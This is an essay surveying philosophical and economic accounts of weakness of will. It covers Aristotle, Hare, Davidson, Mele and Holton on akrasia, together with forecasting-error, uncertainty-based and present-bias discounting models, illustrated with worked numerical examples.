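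Suppose something does take up the equivalent of four tasks every day, but each day she believes that tomorrow will be clear. She does three tasks today and leaves seven for tomorrow. When the next demand arrives, the total burden over the two days is 7² + 11² = 170, whereas doing five tasks each day would have made it 9² + 9² = 162. She forecast the outcome wrongly, but she did not act against her judgement, because given what she believed about tomorrow, putting off the two tasks was the best thing to do.

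Binding herself to five tasks a day would leave her 8 units better off if the demand recurs and 8 worse off if today is exceptional. Because she always believes today is exceptional, she doesn't want to be bound when the demand arrives. Beforehand, she expects few demands on either day, so she sees no need to commit. Breig and colleagues show that even after she learns how often demands arrive, she might want commitment more or less than before, depending on details of the costs. In their experiment, they found signs of both optimism and present bias.

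The model takes the optimism as given. Kahneman and Tversky explain that people are optimistic because they overlook the record. Other economists have treated beliefs as something people partly choose, weighing the harm of a wrong forecast against the self-esteem or motivation that a hopeful one gives them. If that is right, the woman benefits in some way from her error, and correcting it may not leave her better off overall. Optimism can also explain regrets that look like the result of weakness. Breig and colleagues report a study by Börsch-Supan and colleagues of people who wished they had saved more earlier in life. Financial shocks explained much more of this regret than present bias did.

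### Heinzelmann's illusion of uncertainty

The economists' models leave little for philosophers to call weakness of will. The philosopher Nora Heinzelmann keeps the term and considers the behaviour irrational, but she still attributes it to an underestimate. *Weakness of Will and Delay Discounting* (Heinzelmann 2023) argues that weak-willed behaviour depends on uncertainty about whether or when a good will arrive, and that a cognitive bias leads people to underestimate "the greater good they think they ought to and can obtain".

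Heinzelmann (2024) doesn't think that weakness of will and discounting are the same thing. *Précis zu Weakness of Will and Delay Discounting*, a summary of her book, concentrates on cases where they overlap. In one, a health-conscious person at a philosophy workshop plans to refuse the doughnuts and eat her own apple in the coffee break, but she takes a doughnut when someone offers her one. Ordinary discounting describes this well, because she can have the doughnut immediately and the apple only later.

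No rule that merely gives less weight to later rewards can explain why some children in Mischel's marshmallow experiments wait for a while and then give up. Suppose a child waits for five minutes and then takes the single marshmallow. Since she waited at first, two marshmallows after the full delay must have been worth more to her than one at once. After five minutes the remaining delay is shorter, so the two should be worth even more to her, while the one is worth the same as before. She should therefore keep waiting. This is a serious gap in the account, since such a child is a standard example of weak will.

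Heinzelmann fills the gap with a discounting model from economics in which the weight given to a reward depends on risk and uncertainty as well as delay, since the reward may come earlier or later than expected, or never. She adds that these influences may work without the person's awareness or direct control, as optical illusions and implicit prejudices do. On this view, weakness of will is subtler than reason losing a fight with desire, and she names the *Protagoras* and Descartes as forerunners.

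On her account the weak-willed person makes an error, but whether that error is irrational depends on the theory of rationality one accepts. It may be irrational because the person's preferences are incoherent, or because the person ignores reasons of prudence. But some theorists judge a way of thinking by how well it suits the environment. On their view, a strong preference for immediate rewards may be rational where life is unstable and promises are often broken, but a handicap where promises are reliable.

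It is less clear how the underestimate relates to the person's better judgement. If the bias lowers her considered estimate of the apple, she now thinks the doughnut is better, which is the kind of shift in judgement Socrates described. If she still judges that she ought to wait for the apple, as Heinzelmann's wording suggests, the underestimate must affect her choice without changing that judgement, which would allow real akrasia. The comparison with optical illusions could support either reading, since a person may or may not act on an appearance she knows to be false.

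### When giving up is a sound forecast

McGuire and Kable, whose work Gabaix and Laibson describe, showed how a rational learner can start waiting for an uncertain reward and then give up. If the reward doesn't come when she thought it probably would, she concludes from the delay that it may still be a long time coming, and takes what is available now.

Suppose a child waiting for a second marshmallow doesn't know how long the adult will be gone. She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a short errand, which could end at any moment in the next ten minutes, and a 20 per cent chance that the adult will be gone for an hour. Her expected wait is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16 minutes. If the adult isn't back after ten minutes, the short errand is ruled out and the remaining wait is 50 minutes. A second marshmallow may well be worth a 16-minute wait but not a 50-minute one. A child who gives up at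 this point is acting on what she has learned, and it would be a mistake to call her weak-willed. This explanation would not apply if the adult had told her the wait was exactly fifteen minutes and she believed it.

People may also doubt that the reward will come at all. The standard measure of this doubt is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a future reward will disappear. When the rate is constant and known, the chance that the reward survives falls by the same fraction in each period, which gives constant-rate discounting. In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou asked what happens when the rate is constant but the person doesn't know what it is. Suppose someone has promised you money, and you think he is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. If he is reliable, the promise never fails. If he is unreliable, the chance that it still holds halves every day. Overall,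 the chance that the promise holds is 0.75 after one day, 0.625 after two and about 0.56 after three. The first day removes a quarter of the value, but the third removes only a tenth of what was left. If the possible hazard rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance that the reward survives to time t is exactly 1 / (1 + kt), as *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out.

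Sozou thus derived the same hyperbola as Gabaix and Laibson from a different kind of uncertainty. His is about the world, and an expert would share it, whereas theirs is in the person's own forecast, and an expert would have much less of it. Sozou also assumed that a delayed reward is worth exactly its expected value to the person, which, as *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out, leaves no room for a dislike of waiting as such. Someone who discounts as Sozou describes makes no mistake, provided her doubts are reasonable.

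This account doesn't explain why people abandon their plans. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) noticed in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that it predicts people will become more willing to keep to them. If the promise in the example still holds after three days, you have good evidence that the man is reliable, and the chance that the promise will last another day has risen from 0.75 to about 0.94. You should now be more willing to wait than you were at the start. Dasgupta and Maskin apply the point to someone who decides in February to do a seven-hour tax return on 1 April instead of an eight-hour one on 15 April. By late March, Congress has still not repealed the tax laws, so the task is less likely to disappear than it seemed in February. She should be more determined to do it on 1 April, yet many people put it off.

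Sozou's account explains why people asked on a single day are more patient when choosing between rewards on two distant dates than on two near ones, but people who answer this way have not broken a resolution.

Dasgupta and Maskin show how uncertainty about when a reward will come can produce a real change of mind. In their example, a blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. The raspberries are worth 10 and should ripen on day 10, while the blackberries are worth 14 and should ripen on day 14. Crows may strip a bush at any time, at a rate of about 10 per cent a day, and there is a 2 per cent chance each day that either crop will ripen early. At the start, the blackberries have an expected value of about 4.6 and the raspberries 4.2, so the bird should watch the blackberries. Without the chance of early ripening, the raspberries would have the higher expected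 value from the start.

As the days pass and nothing ripens, the bird loses part of that chance, and the loss matters more for the blackberries because they are worth more. By day 10 the raspberries are ready and worth 10, while waiting for the blackberries is worth only 9.6, so the bird does best to switch to the raspberries. Its preference has reversed without any error, and it would gain nothing by committing itself in advance.

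Dasgupta and Maskin propose that evolution gave animals urges that work well on average, and they don't suppose that birds or people do these sums. An animal can often see how large a reward is and roughly when it will come, but not the odds that it will come early, so it relies on an inherited urge to switch. That urge leads to mistakes where rewards have no chance of arriving early, as in most laboratory experiments. An individual who makes this mistake may have made no forecast at all.

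Experiments confirm that distrust can make people less willing to wait for a reward. In *Delaying gratification depends on social trust*, people were less willing to wait for a reward from someone they thought untrustworthy, even though the rewards were the same and they had judged the person only from a description or a face. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, three- and four-year-olds could wait up to 900 seconds for a second marshmallow. They waited about 734 seconds on average in the baseline condition, but only 535 seconds in one group and 394 in another after an adult had failed to keep commitments. The adult's failures had turned out well for the group that waited 394 seconds, so the children may have been reacting to her unreliability more than to any harm it did. Neither study shows that a forecast explains why a child who trusts the adult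 still gives in.

Asking people what they expect may not reveal the forecast they acted on. Skylark, Farmer and Bahemia (2021), in *Inference and preference in intertemporal choice*, offered people a choice between money now and money later, but hid either the later amount or the length of the delay. People who estimated the missing figure before choosing made more hopeful estimates, and were then more likely to wait, than people who chose first. If people simply formed a forecast and acted on it, the order should have made no difference. Skylark and colleagues conclude that people partly construct their estimates from their choices. Someone who has just eaten a doughnut and says she never expected much from the apple may have come up with that explanation afterwards.

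### Lapses in familiar situations

Many lapses involve no obvious uncertainty. Someone who has pressed the snooze button every weekday for ten years knows what a late start is like. Her case is especially hard to explain with the noise model, because experience should change her prior as well as reduce her errors. If late mornings have always left her 8 units worse off, she expects the same from the next one before she imagines it, and shading her estimate towards that average makes it more accurate. Gabaix and Laibson accept that as-if discounting disappears once people are fully informed. If she goes on oversleeping, their model doesn't explain it, but they don't have to claim that it does, since they also allow for present bias.

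The objection has less force when only the activity is familiar. A man who has smoked for thirty years knows what smoking is like but not what it is like to die from it, and he can't see how much any single cigarette adds to the risk. Each time he lights one, he has to imagine a distant and uncertain harm, much as he did at eighteen. People saving for retirement have a similar problem, because most retire only once.

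People can also know their past results and not use them to forecast. A student who has handed in every essay late may sincerely believe that this one will be on time, because she forecasts from her plan for this essay and not from what happened to the others. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation suits such cases well, since neglecting past results makes the error persist. It explains missed deadlines much better than it explains pressing the snooze button, where nothing unexpected happens.

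A defender of the forecasting view can say that the sleeper knows the consequences of staying in bed but doesn't think of them at seven in the morning. In the version of Gabaix and Laibson's model where people think of only some of an option's effects, being half asleep would make them think of fewer. People do choose less patiently when they are drunk or distracted. On this account the lapse is a judgement shift, which is plausible if she gives the late start no thought. If she mutters that she will regret this and presses the button anyway, she has thought of the consequences, and the defender has to argue that she underestimates how bad they will be.

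Dasgupta and Maskin's account fits her better, because an urge that evolution shaped for typical conditions can persist after the individual has learned how things turn out. In the pigeon experiments by Howard Rachlin, Leonard Green and Ainslie, few birds in early rounds regularly pecked the key that removed the later choice. Most of those that came to use it had often switched before. With repetition, the birds kept the urge but learned a way round it. Dasgupta and Maskin find it puzzling that evolution didn't equip animals to turn the urge off instead, and suggest that this may be too hard physiologically.

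On this view, bad forecasting explains why the urge exists, because the urge is based on odds that no longer apply. It doesn't describe a person who feels the urge and gives in despite knowing that those odds don't apply to her.

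## Philosophers who hold that people can act against a judgement they still hold

Most people imagine an akratic person as someone who feels an urge, knows that following it is a mistake and follows it anyway. Aristotle, in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, thought such people existed. He wrote that Socrates' denial "plainly contradicts the observed facts", and pointed out that before the passion comes on, the akratic man does not think he ought to act as he does. But he also took over Socrates' question of what sort of ignorance is involved if such a man acts through ignorance.

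### Aristotle's half-agreement with Socrates

Some people had suggested that the akratic, or weak-willed, man acts against opinion and never against knowledge. Aristotle thought this distinction made no difference, because some men are as sure of their opinions as others are of what they know. He instead distinguished having knowledge from using it. A man may believe that dry food is good for everyone, that he is a man, and that food of a certain kind is dry, yet fail to register that the food in front of him is of that kind. He then acts against the general principle while still knowing it.

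Passion can put knowledge out of use in this way. Anger and sexual appetite visibly change the body, and Aristotle compared a man in their grip to someone asleep, mad or drunk. What the man says at the time doesn't prove that he is using his knowledge, since a drunk can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles, and beginners in a science can repeat its phrases before they understand them. On this account, a dieter who says "I really shouldn't" as she takes the cake is like an actor speaking lines. She also believes that sweet things are pleasant and can see that this one is sweet, and her appetite leads her to take it.

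Aristotle admitted that the position Socrates wanted "actually seems to result", because passion overpowers only a person's grasp of the particular case, not knowledge in the full sense. This concession means that nobody eats a cake while fully aware, at that moment, that she should not eat it. But Aristotle disagreed with Socrates about the cause. Socrates thought the person misjudges the size of a pleasure and that the art of measurement would cure him. Aristotle thought the person loses the use of something he knows and gets it back as a drunk sobers up. Aristotle blames him because he acts willingly, but considers his principles sound. The self-indulgent person thinks he should always pursue the pleasure at hand, and so never repents.

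The comparison with drunkenness fits some lapses better than others. Aristotle separated impetuous people, who act on emotion without deliberating, from weak people, who deliberate and then don't stand by their conclusion. An impetuous person can easily overlook something he knows. A weak person may have just worked out that she should leave this cake alone, and it is hard to say what she has failed to notice. Aristotle thought weak people worse than impetuous ones because they give in to a weaker passion, which makes the comparison harder to apply to them. His only answer to this difficulty was to liken the akratic person to people who get drunk on very little wine.

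### Hare's denial and Austin's ice cream

Socrates simply asserted that people act on what they think best. In 1952 R. M. Hare supplied an argument, which Stroud and Svirsky set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Hare held that the function of a judgement such as "I ought to write the report" is to guide conduct, and that it can do so only if it settles the question "What shall I do?" A description of the facts cannot settle that question, so the judgement must commit anyone who accepts it to a command to themselves, such as "Let me write the report." Accepting that command sincerely means obeying it when the time comes, if one is able to. Hare's argument therefore implies that if a woman says she ought to write the report but watches television instead, either she was unable to write it or she does not really think she ought to.

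Hare used both diagnoses. His example of inability is Medea, who in Greek myth kills her own children, because her emotions leave her powerless. Other people use "ought" in what Hare called an "inverted-commas" sense. When they say they ought to do something, they mean only that most people, or the recognised authorities, would say so, and they have made no judgement of their own.

He thought the only alternative was to deny any connection between evaluation and action. Thinking an act the best one available and not doing it would then be no odder than thinking a stone the roundest one nearby and picking up a different one. Since akrasia does strike people as odd, this is a difficulty for anyone who rejects his argument.

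In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin described a case that fits neither diagnosis comfortably. An ice-cream pudding is served at High Table, where the senior members of a college dine, with one segment for each diner. Austin is tempted to take two, and does, but he doesn't snatch them or wolf them down while his colleagues look on in dismay. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," he wrote. He blamed Plato and Aristotle for the habit of confusing yielding to temptation with losing control of oneself, and did not mention Hare.

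Austin's example is strong evidence against inability as a general explanation. It is weaker evidence against the inverted-commas diagnosis, because Austin says only that he might conceivably be going against his principles, and a man who calmly takes a second portion may think that equal shares are a rule for other people. Stroud and Svirsky grant that people sometimes pay lip service to standards they don't accept, but doubt that this covers every case. In their example, someone stays on the sofa in front of the television after judging that it is time to start marking papers. Her judgement is about how to spend her own evening and doesn't depend on anyone's conventions.

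Alfred Mele has defended the possibility of akrasia since the 1980s. In his encyclopedia entry *Weakness of the Will*, he challenges an assumption behind arguments like Hare's, that judging an action best is enough for intending to do it. Mele's counterexample is a compulsive hand-washer who thinks it best not to wash his hands now but washes them anyway, on purpose. If the assumption were true, he would be washing intentionally while intending not to wash. It is much more likely that he intends to wash despite judging it best not to. But if compulsive people can intend something other than what they judge best, we need a further argument to show that no one else can. Mele also doubts that being unable to do the better thing means being compelled to do the worse one. Bob, who is dieting, thinks he should order a salad but orders a steak. Even if he could not bring himself to order the salad,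 nothing forced him to order the steak, since he was also tempted by the hamburger.

### Davidson's two kinds of judgement

Donald Davidson wanted to allow for akrasia while keeping the tie between judgement and action. He thought nobody could prove that akratic actions occur, but he was certain that they do. His definition requires the akratic person to judge, "all things considered", that an alternative she believes open to her would be better. He also stated two principles that he found very hard to give up.

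P1. If someone wants to do a more than she wants to do b, and believes herself free to do either, then she will intentionally do a if she does either of them intentionally.

P2. If someone judges that it would be better to do a than b, then she wants to do a more than she wants to do b.

Davidson's principles P1 and P2 together imply that a person who thinks herself free never intentionally does what she judges worse. He reconciled them with weakness of will by noting that its definition contains the phrase "all things considered", while P2 does not.

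The phrase matters because of how people weigh reasons. The woman with the report may think that writing is better in light of tomorrow's benefit, and that television is better in light of how tired she is. She can't drop these qualifications, or she would be committed to contradictory conclusions. When she puts all her reasons together, she thinks that writing is better in light of everything relevant. This thought is still conditional, because it relates writing to a body of reasons, and she has not yet concluded outright that writing is better. Stroud and Svirsky compare her to Hercule Poirot, who may observe that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard and still not conclude that Mustard is the murderer.

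P2 applies only to unconditional judgements, so an akratic person can judge that writing is better, all things considered, without wanting to write more than she wants to watch television. Tappolet and Tenenbaum, in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, read Davidson as saying that she then judges unconditionally that television is better, and acts on that judgement.

She has not contradicted herself, because no unconditional conclusion follows logically from a conditional one. But Davidson held that she is irrational, because she breaks what he called the principle of continence, which is to "perform the action judged best on the basis of all available relevant reasons". She has a reason for watching television, since she enjoys it, but in her own view she has no reason for watching it instead of writing. Davidson concluded that she cannot fully make sense of her own conduct. Most philosophers have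 agreed with him that akrasia is irrational, though Nomy Arpaly and Alison McIntyre deny that it always is.

### Sam and the bottle

In 1979 Michael Bratman described a case that Davidson's theory does not allow for. Sam is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine, although he has to be up early with a clear head. A friend points out that his reasons for abstaining are clearly stronger than his reasons for drinking, and asks how he can have thought it best to drink. Sam denies thinking so and replies, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking."

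Sam has drawn the unconditional conclusion, unlike Poirot, who holds back because more evidence may turn up. By P1 and P2, if Sam thinks himself free to stop, he cannot judge outright that abstaining is better and go on drinking, so Davidson has to say that Sam is wrong about his own mind. The drinking proves that Sam has really judged in its favour only if P1 and P2 are true, which is what his case was meant to test. Robert Audi made the same complaint in the same year, that the action Davidson showed to be possible falls short of akrasia in the strict sense. Davidson ends up closer to Hare than he intended, though he has fewer cases to redescribe.

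The example depends on taking Sam at his word. Tenenbaum asks why a person's sincere statement should be better evidence of what she thinks best than her behaviour is. Perhaps she changes her mind as she reaches for the glass and changes it back the next morning. Hyperbolic discounting would predict something like this if people's judgements of what is best change with their preferences, and experiments could help settle whether they do.

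Tenenbaum replies to the claim that such people have changed their minds with the example of a divorce lawyer who has a famous client. The lawyer knows that gossiping about her would be unfair and could end his career, and he has often resisted the temptation. At a party where everyone is gossiping, he tells one of her stories and immediately thinks this was tremendously stupid. If he changed his mind, he dropped a settled and well-founded judgement for reasons he could see were bad, then recovered it moments later, with no new information either time. That would be at least as irrational as akrasia, and more complicated. This is a good answer to someone who denies akrasia in order to make people look more reasonable, but a weaker one to Socrates, who thought that appearances do make people change their minds back and forth without good reason.

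### Mele: wanting more than one values

Davidson kept P2, the claim that a person wants most what she judges best. Mele replaces it with two claims about where judgements and desires come from. The first is that our judgements about what is best normally rest on how we evaluate the things we want. The second is that the strength of a want depends on that evaluation, but also on how near the thing seems, how vividly we see or imagine it, and which of its features hold our attention. These other influences can change the strength of a want without changing the evaluation to the same degree.

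In Mele's example, Jack believes it would be better to study tonight for tomorrow's test than to go to a friend's party, but he goes to the party anyway. Philosophers have found this puzzling because Jack already took his wish for fun into account when he judged that studying was better. Mele's answer, which the many could also have given Socrates, is that Jack took into account how much the fun was worth to him, not how strongly it would draw him. Because the party is only hours away, its pull may be out of proportion to the value Jack puts on it.

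Bratman warned against separating judgement from action too sharply. If judging something best had no special connection with action, deliberating about what is best would matter no more than deliberating about what is chic, and would move only those who happened to care. Mele avoids this by holding that our judgements about what is best draw on what we want and therefore usually motivate us, though not always enough to make us act on them.

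A harder objection is that his account makes the akratic person look like a compulsive one. If a desire moves her against her judgement, she may not be acting freely. Gary Watson thinks she is not, and in 1977 he asked why a weak-willed drinker fails to resist. He argued that she can't have chosen not to resist, because that would mean changing her judgement. Nor can she have thought resistance wasn't worth the effort, since her judgement already implied that it was. If she misjudged how much effort she would need, she made a bad forecast, which Watson called a different fault from weakness of will. He concluded that she was unable to resist.

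Mele challenges Watson's claim that choosing not to resist means changing one's judgement. In his example, a boy called Alex agrees with his friend Bob to become blood brothers by cutting their palms and shaking hands. Alex weighs his dislike of being cut against his reasons for going ahead, judges it best to do it at once, and moves the knife towards his hand. When he sees the blade close to his skin, he stops on purpose. He hasn't changed his mind about what is best, and he is annoyed with himself for losing his nerve. Soon afterwards he tries again without looking, and succeeds. Mele argues that the story makes sense as told, and that Watson needs to give a reason for thinking it doesn't.

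Alex's case also illustrates why Mele calls such people free. Few desires are irresistible, and people can change how strong their own desires are. They can look away, concentrate on what they will gain by holding out, promise themselves a reward, or picture a wedge of chocolate pie as a wedge of chewing tobacco. Even someone who wants the pie more than she wants to refuse it may still be motivated enough to do one of these things, because they can be easier than refusing the pie, just as looking away from a knife takes less courage than watching it cut. This explanation works well for Alex and Sam, but less well for a woman horrified by what she finds herself doing. Sarah Buss and Tenenbaum raise the worry about compulsion against accounts like Mele's, and they have a strong case where the desire seems wholly alien to the person.

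### Holton: giving up a resolution too readily

All these philosophers take weakness of will to be akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement. Richard Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, thinks the two are different failings. He imagines a man who is convinced by the arguments for giving up meat but goes on eating it. If the man has repeatedly vowed to stop and keeps giving in, he is weak-willed. If he cheerfully admits that he never intended to stop, he is akratic, and there is something odd and even culpable about him, but we would not ordinarily call him weak-willed.

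For Holton, a resolution is an intention formed partly to hold out against desires that the person expects to have. A person is weak-willed, on his account, when she unreasonably revises a resolution in the face of the desires it was meant to defeat. Someone who abandons a plan to eat at one restaurant because another takes her fancy is merely fickle, because she had made no resolution. The revision must be unreasonable because some resolutions deserve to be broken. If a man resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, and after one day his thirst is far stronger than he imagined, he would be stubborn to persist.

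On this definition, the woman who resolved on Monday to write her report and watches television on Tuesday can be weak-willed whether she still thinks writing is better or now thinks television is. Holton notes that the later desire can affect her judgement. His account therefore covers many lapses that do not count as akrasia. It also avoids the old puzzle of how akrasia is possible, because nobody doubts that people abandon resolutions. He thinks we need to explain how people ever keep them, and he attributes this to willpower, a separate faculty that takes effort to use.

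Holton said he was describing what ordinary people mean by weakness of will. Mele objected that this was an empirical question, and Tenenbaum reports that Holton's evidence was anecdotal and that systematic tests did not support him. Holton and May, in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, then examined Mele's studies, ran their own experiments and concluded that neither Holton nor Mele had been quite right. They suggest that the ordinary notion is a loose cluster without a strict definition, and that several factors affect when people apply it. Stroud and Svirsky (2019), in *Notes to Weakness of Will*, observe that Holton became less sure of his original reading.

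Tenenbaum's deeper objection to Holton is that revising a resolution may not be a fault in itself. A man with anorexic tendencies, whom dessert would not harm, resolves never to eat it. When someone serves him one, he reconsiders and decides that he should enjoy himself more. Holton can agree that this revision is reasonable, but he then needs to explain what makes other revisions unreasonable. Tenenbaum's explanation is that the person has often judged that she reasons badly when tempted and should not reopen the question. If she reopens it anyway, she acts against that judgement, which is akrasia. A former heavy drinker who judges that she should never drink, and then has a beer, goes wrong in the same way whether or not she also made a resolution. *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* (2019), a reply to Holton that draws on Aristotle, likewise treats akrasia as the central failure and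 broken resolutions as unsuccessful attempts to deal with it. This leaves out people who have no view about when to trust their own reasoning. If such a person resolves to write a report but then simply comes to prefer watching television, Holton's definition may cover her, but she is not akratic.

### Lapsing with perfect foresight

If the woman knew exactly what burdens and benefits writing the report would bring, Socrates would expect her to write it. Hare also denied akrasia, but he would not expect this, because he held that no description of the facts determines what to do. On his view, she could foresee everything correctly and never tell herself to write the report, but once she sincerely judged that she ought to write it, only inability could stop her.

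For Aristotle, it matters whether she is using her foresight at the time. Her knowledge on Monday is not enough, because appetite may stop her from using it on Tuesday. If she kept it fully in mind as it applied to this report on this evening, she would write. His view is close to the version of Gabaix and Laibson's model in which people bring only some of an option's effects to mind, except that he attributes the omissions to appetite.

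On Davidson's account, she can forecast accurately and still watch television instead of writing. She counts the benefit of 8 and the effort of 6 among her reasons, correctly concludes that her reasons favour writing, and goes wrong only after that. But Davidson holds that she cannot also judge outright that writing is better. Bratman and Mele think she can make that judgement and still watch television. On Mele's view, the nearness of the television strengthens her desire to watch it without changing what she expects from either option, so she has no mistaken forecast for better information to correct.

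She can also be weak-willed in Holton's sense while forecasting outcomes perfectly, but this depends on what she predicts about herself. If she expects no temptation on Tuesday, she has no reason to form a resolution, and her plan to write is an ordinary intention. If she is certain that she will give in, she probably cannot resolve to write, since people do not seem able to intend what they are sure they won't do. She apparently has to foresee the temptation without being certain that she will yield to it.

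## Present bias: giving extra weight to what is immediate

Strotz showed that a person whose forecasts all prove correct can still abandon her plans, because she gives a pleasure more weight as it gets closer. He saw nothing "patently irrational" in dropping yesterday's plan when it is no longer the best one, and wrote that the man who drops it "is a different person with a new discount function".

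Many economists who study self-control have followed him and, like Socrates, think that people do what seems best to them at the time. But Socrates thought that nearness makes a pleasure look bigger than it is, while these economists think it makes a person care more about a pleasure whose size she sees correctly. Frederick and colleagues observe that people do not regard their departures from constant-rate discounting as errors. That fits the economists' view, but someone misled by an appearance she could not detect would not think she had made an error either.

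Strotz supposed that most of us are born overvaluing what is near, and that parents and social pressure then teach us to plan consistently. In his view, we splurge or binge when the original tendency takes over again. He thought the army and used-car dealers understood this well. The United States Army offered volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted, and dealers sold cars with nothing to pay for two months. Both offers appeal to people who will accept a burden as long as it starts later.

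### Two formulas

Strotz did not say what discount function people have, but psychologists who worked with animals proposed one. In the experiments that Ainslie reviews, pigeons chose between a small amount of food and a larger amount a fixed time later. They tended to choose the larger amount when both were some way off, and the smaller when it was close. Animals show the same pattern with pain. In one experiment, they pressed a lever that committed them to a small early shock, which removed a later choice between taking that shock at once and taking a larger one after a delay. Animals don't learn about temptation from culture or an experimenter's hints, so Ainslie takes these results to reveal something basic about how reward works. But the monkeys whose impatience almost disappeared when they searched for food are a reason for caution, since an animal may also fail to understand its task.

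The curve that psychologists most often fit to such choices is the hyperbola that Gabaix and Laibson derived for a patient person,

D(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

where k now measures impatience. Economists found it awkward, because their methods for predicting a single best plan assume constant-rate discounting. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), used a simpler rule that keeps most of those methods:

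D(0) = 1, and D(t) = β × δ^t for every later period.

Phelps and Pollak devised the β-δ model of discounting in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about its descendants. Laibson later applied it to one person at successive times. The factor δ is ordinary constant-rate discounting, and β, when it is below 1, lowers the weight of everything in the future. With Laibson's illustrative values of 0.6 for β and 0.99 for δ, the weights on the present and the next three periods are 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582, so nearly all of the drop comes in the first period after the present.

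For the woman with the unwritten report, β is 0.7 and δ is 1. Her plan to write on Tuesday evening is worth 1.4 to her both a month ahead and on Monday, and it drops to −0.4 only when the evening arrives. A hyperbola with k at 3/7 also gives tomorrow a weight of 0.7, but with it she changes her mind earlier. Writing is worth 0.3 to her a week ahead and 0.1 a day ahead, and it falls to zero about sixteen hours before she is due to start, which is four in the morning if she means to begin at eight in the evening.

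The two rules therefore disagree about choices in which nothing is immediate. Ainslie cites people who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years, but did not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. A hyperbola allows this, but the β-δ rule doesn't, because β reduces all four payments equally. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, point to experiments that delay every payment and find little departure from constant-rate discounting, as the β-δ rule predicts. They grant that few studies have compared the two rules directly. It is also hard to infer time preference from choices about money, which weakens both Ainslie's example and the experiments O'Donoghue and Rabin cite.

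Their best argument for some such rule needs no experiment. Suppose Johnny cares 1 per cent more about today than about tomorrow. If he discounted at a constant rate, he would give a day one year away a weight of 0.99^365, or about 0.026, and so care about forty times as much about today. Nobody is like that. Any noticeable impatience from one day to the next must therefore level off over longer delays, as it does under both formulas. The argument doesn't show what causes this pattern, and Gabaix and Laibson's patient but short-sighted person would show it too.

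### The report and the four films

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) introduced the name "present-biased preferences" and showed how much a person's behaviour depends on what she believes about her own bias. In one example, someone goes to the cinema every Saturday. The films on the next four Saturdays, starting this week, are mediocre, good, great and one starring Johnny Depp, and they are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. She must write a report on one of these Saturdays and miss that day's film. The report's benefit comes later and is the same whenever she writes it, so it doesn't affect her choice of date. β is 1/2 and δ is 1.

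A time-consistent person, whose β is 1, writes on the first Saturday, when the burden is smallest. A present-biased person compares the full burden of writing today with half the burden of writing on the date when she otherwise expects to do it.

| Saturday | Cost of writing today | Cost of waiting, as the naive person sees it | Cost of waiting, as the sophisticated person sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
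| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 13 | must write | must write |

The naive person believes she will be patient from next week on. On the first Saturday she expects to write on the second, a loss that now feels like 2.5, so she goes to the mediocre film. On the second she expects to write on the third, which feels like a loss of 4, compared with 5 for writing that day, so she goes to the good film. On the third she must choose between losing 8 that day and losing 13 the next week, which feels like 6.5, so she goes to the great film. She then has to write on the fourth Saturday and misses the film she most wanted to see.

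The sophisticated person works backwards. She knows that on the third Saturday she would go to the great film and leave the report until the fourth. So on the second Saturday she compares writing then, a loss of 5, with writing on the fourth, a loss that feels like 6.5, and she writes. On the first Saturday she can therefore count on herself to write a week later, a loss that feels like 2.5, so she goes to the mediocre film.

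The naive woman is right about the films, the report and the dates, but she wrongly predicts her own behaviour. If she corrected that prediction, she would become the sophisticated woman, who still puts the report off for a week. The naive woman loses 10 more by missing the Depp film than she would have lost by writing the report on the first Saturday. An accurate prediction would save 8 of that, and the other 2 come from the bias alone. Removing the bias would also remove the false belief, because her expectation that she will be patient would then be true. The present-bias view therefore includes a forecasting failure but does not reduce to one. The failure causes most of the loss in this example, but it can harm only someone who is already biased.

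The naive woman's result is also bad by her own biased standards. On the first Saturday, she would have counted the later loss of 13 as only 6.5, but she would still have given up the mediocre film, worth 3, to avoid it. She did not decide to write on the last Saturday until the third, when the two dates with the smallest losses had passed.

In a second example, accurate forecasting does harm. The woman now has a coupon for one film and can't afford another. A time-consistent person waits for the Johnny Depp film. The naive woman expects to do the same, and she skips the first two films because half of 13 is more than 3 or 5. On the third Saturday, she sees the great film because 8 now is more than half of 13. The sophisticated woman knows that she would give in on the third Saturday. On the second, waiting is therefore worth only half of 8 to her, so she would take the good film, worth 5.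 On the first, waiting is therefore worth only half of 5, so she uses her coupon on the mediocre film, worth 3. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this to the way cooperation unravels in a game with a known last round. Bad forecasting can't be the whole problem, since the woman with perfect forecasts does worst.

Sophistication can even make people too diligent. For example, an author will write a better paper on Saturday or Sunday than on Friday night, but the best sport on television is on Sunday. With certain payoffs, a sophisticated author foresees that she would put off writing on Saturday and miss Sunday's sport, so she writes a weaker paper on Friday night, whereas a time-consistent author would write on Saturday.

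Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, proved how large these effects can get in tasks with any number of steps. When a task involves only effort, a sophisticated person never spends more than 1/β times the least possible total, or about 1.43 times when β is 0.7. No such limit applies to a naive person. Suppose β is 0.7 and a chore gets 30 per cent harder every day. Doing it today takes 1 unit of effort, and tomorrow's 1.3 feels like 0.91, so she waits, and she makes the same choice each day after that. After ten days the chore takes almost fourteen times as much effort. When the task is to collect rewards, the naive person always gets at least β times the best total, but the sophisticated one may get only a tiny fraction of it.

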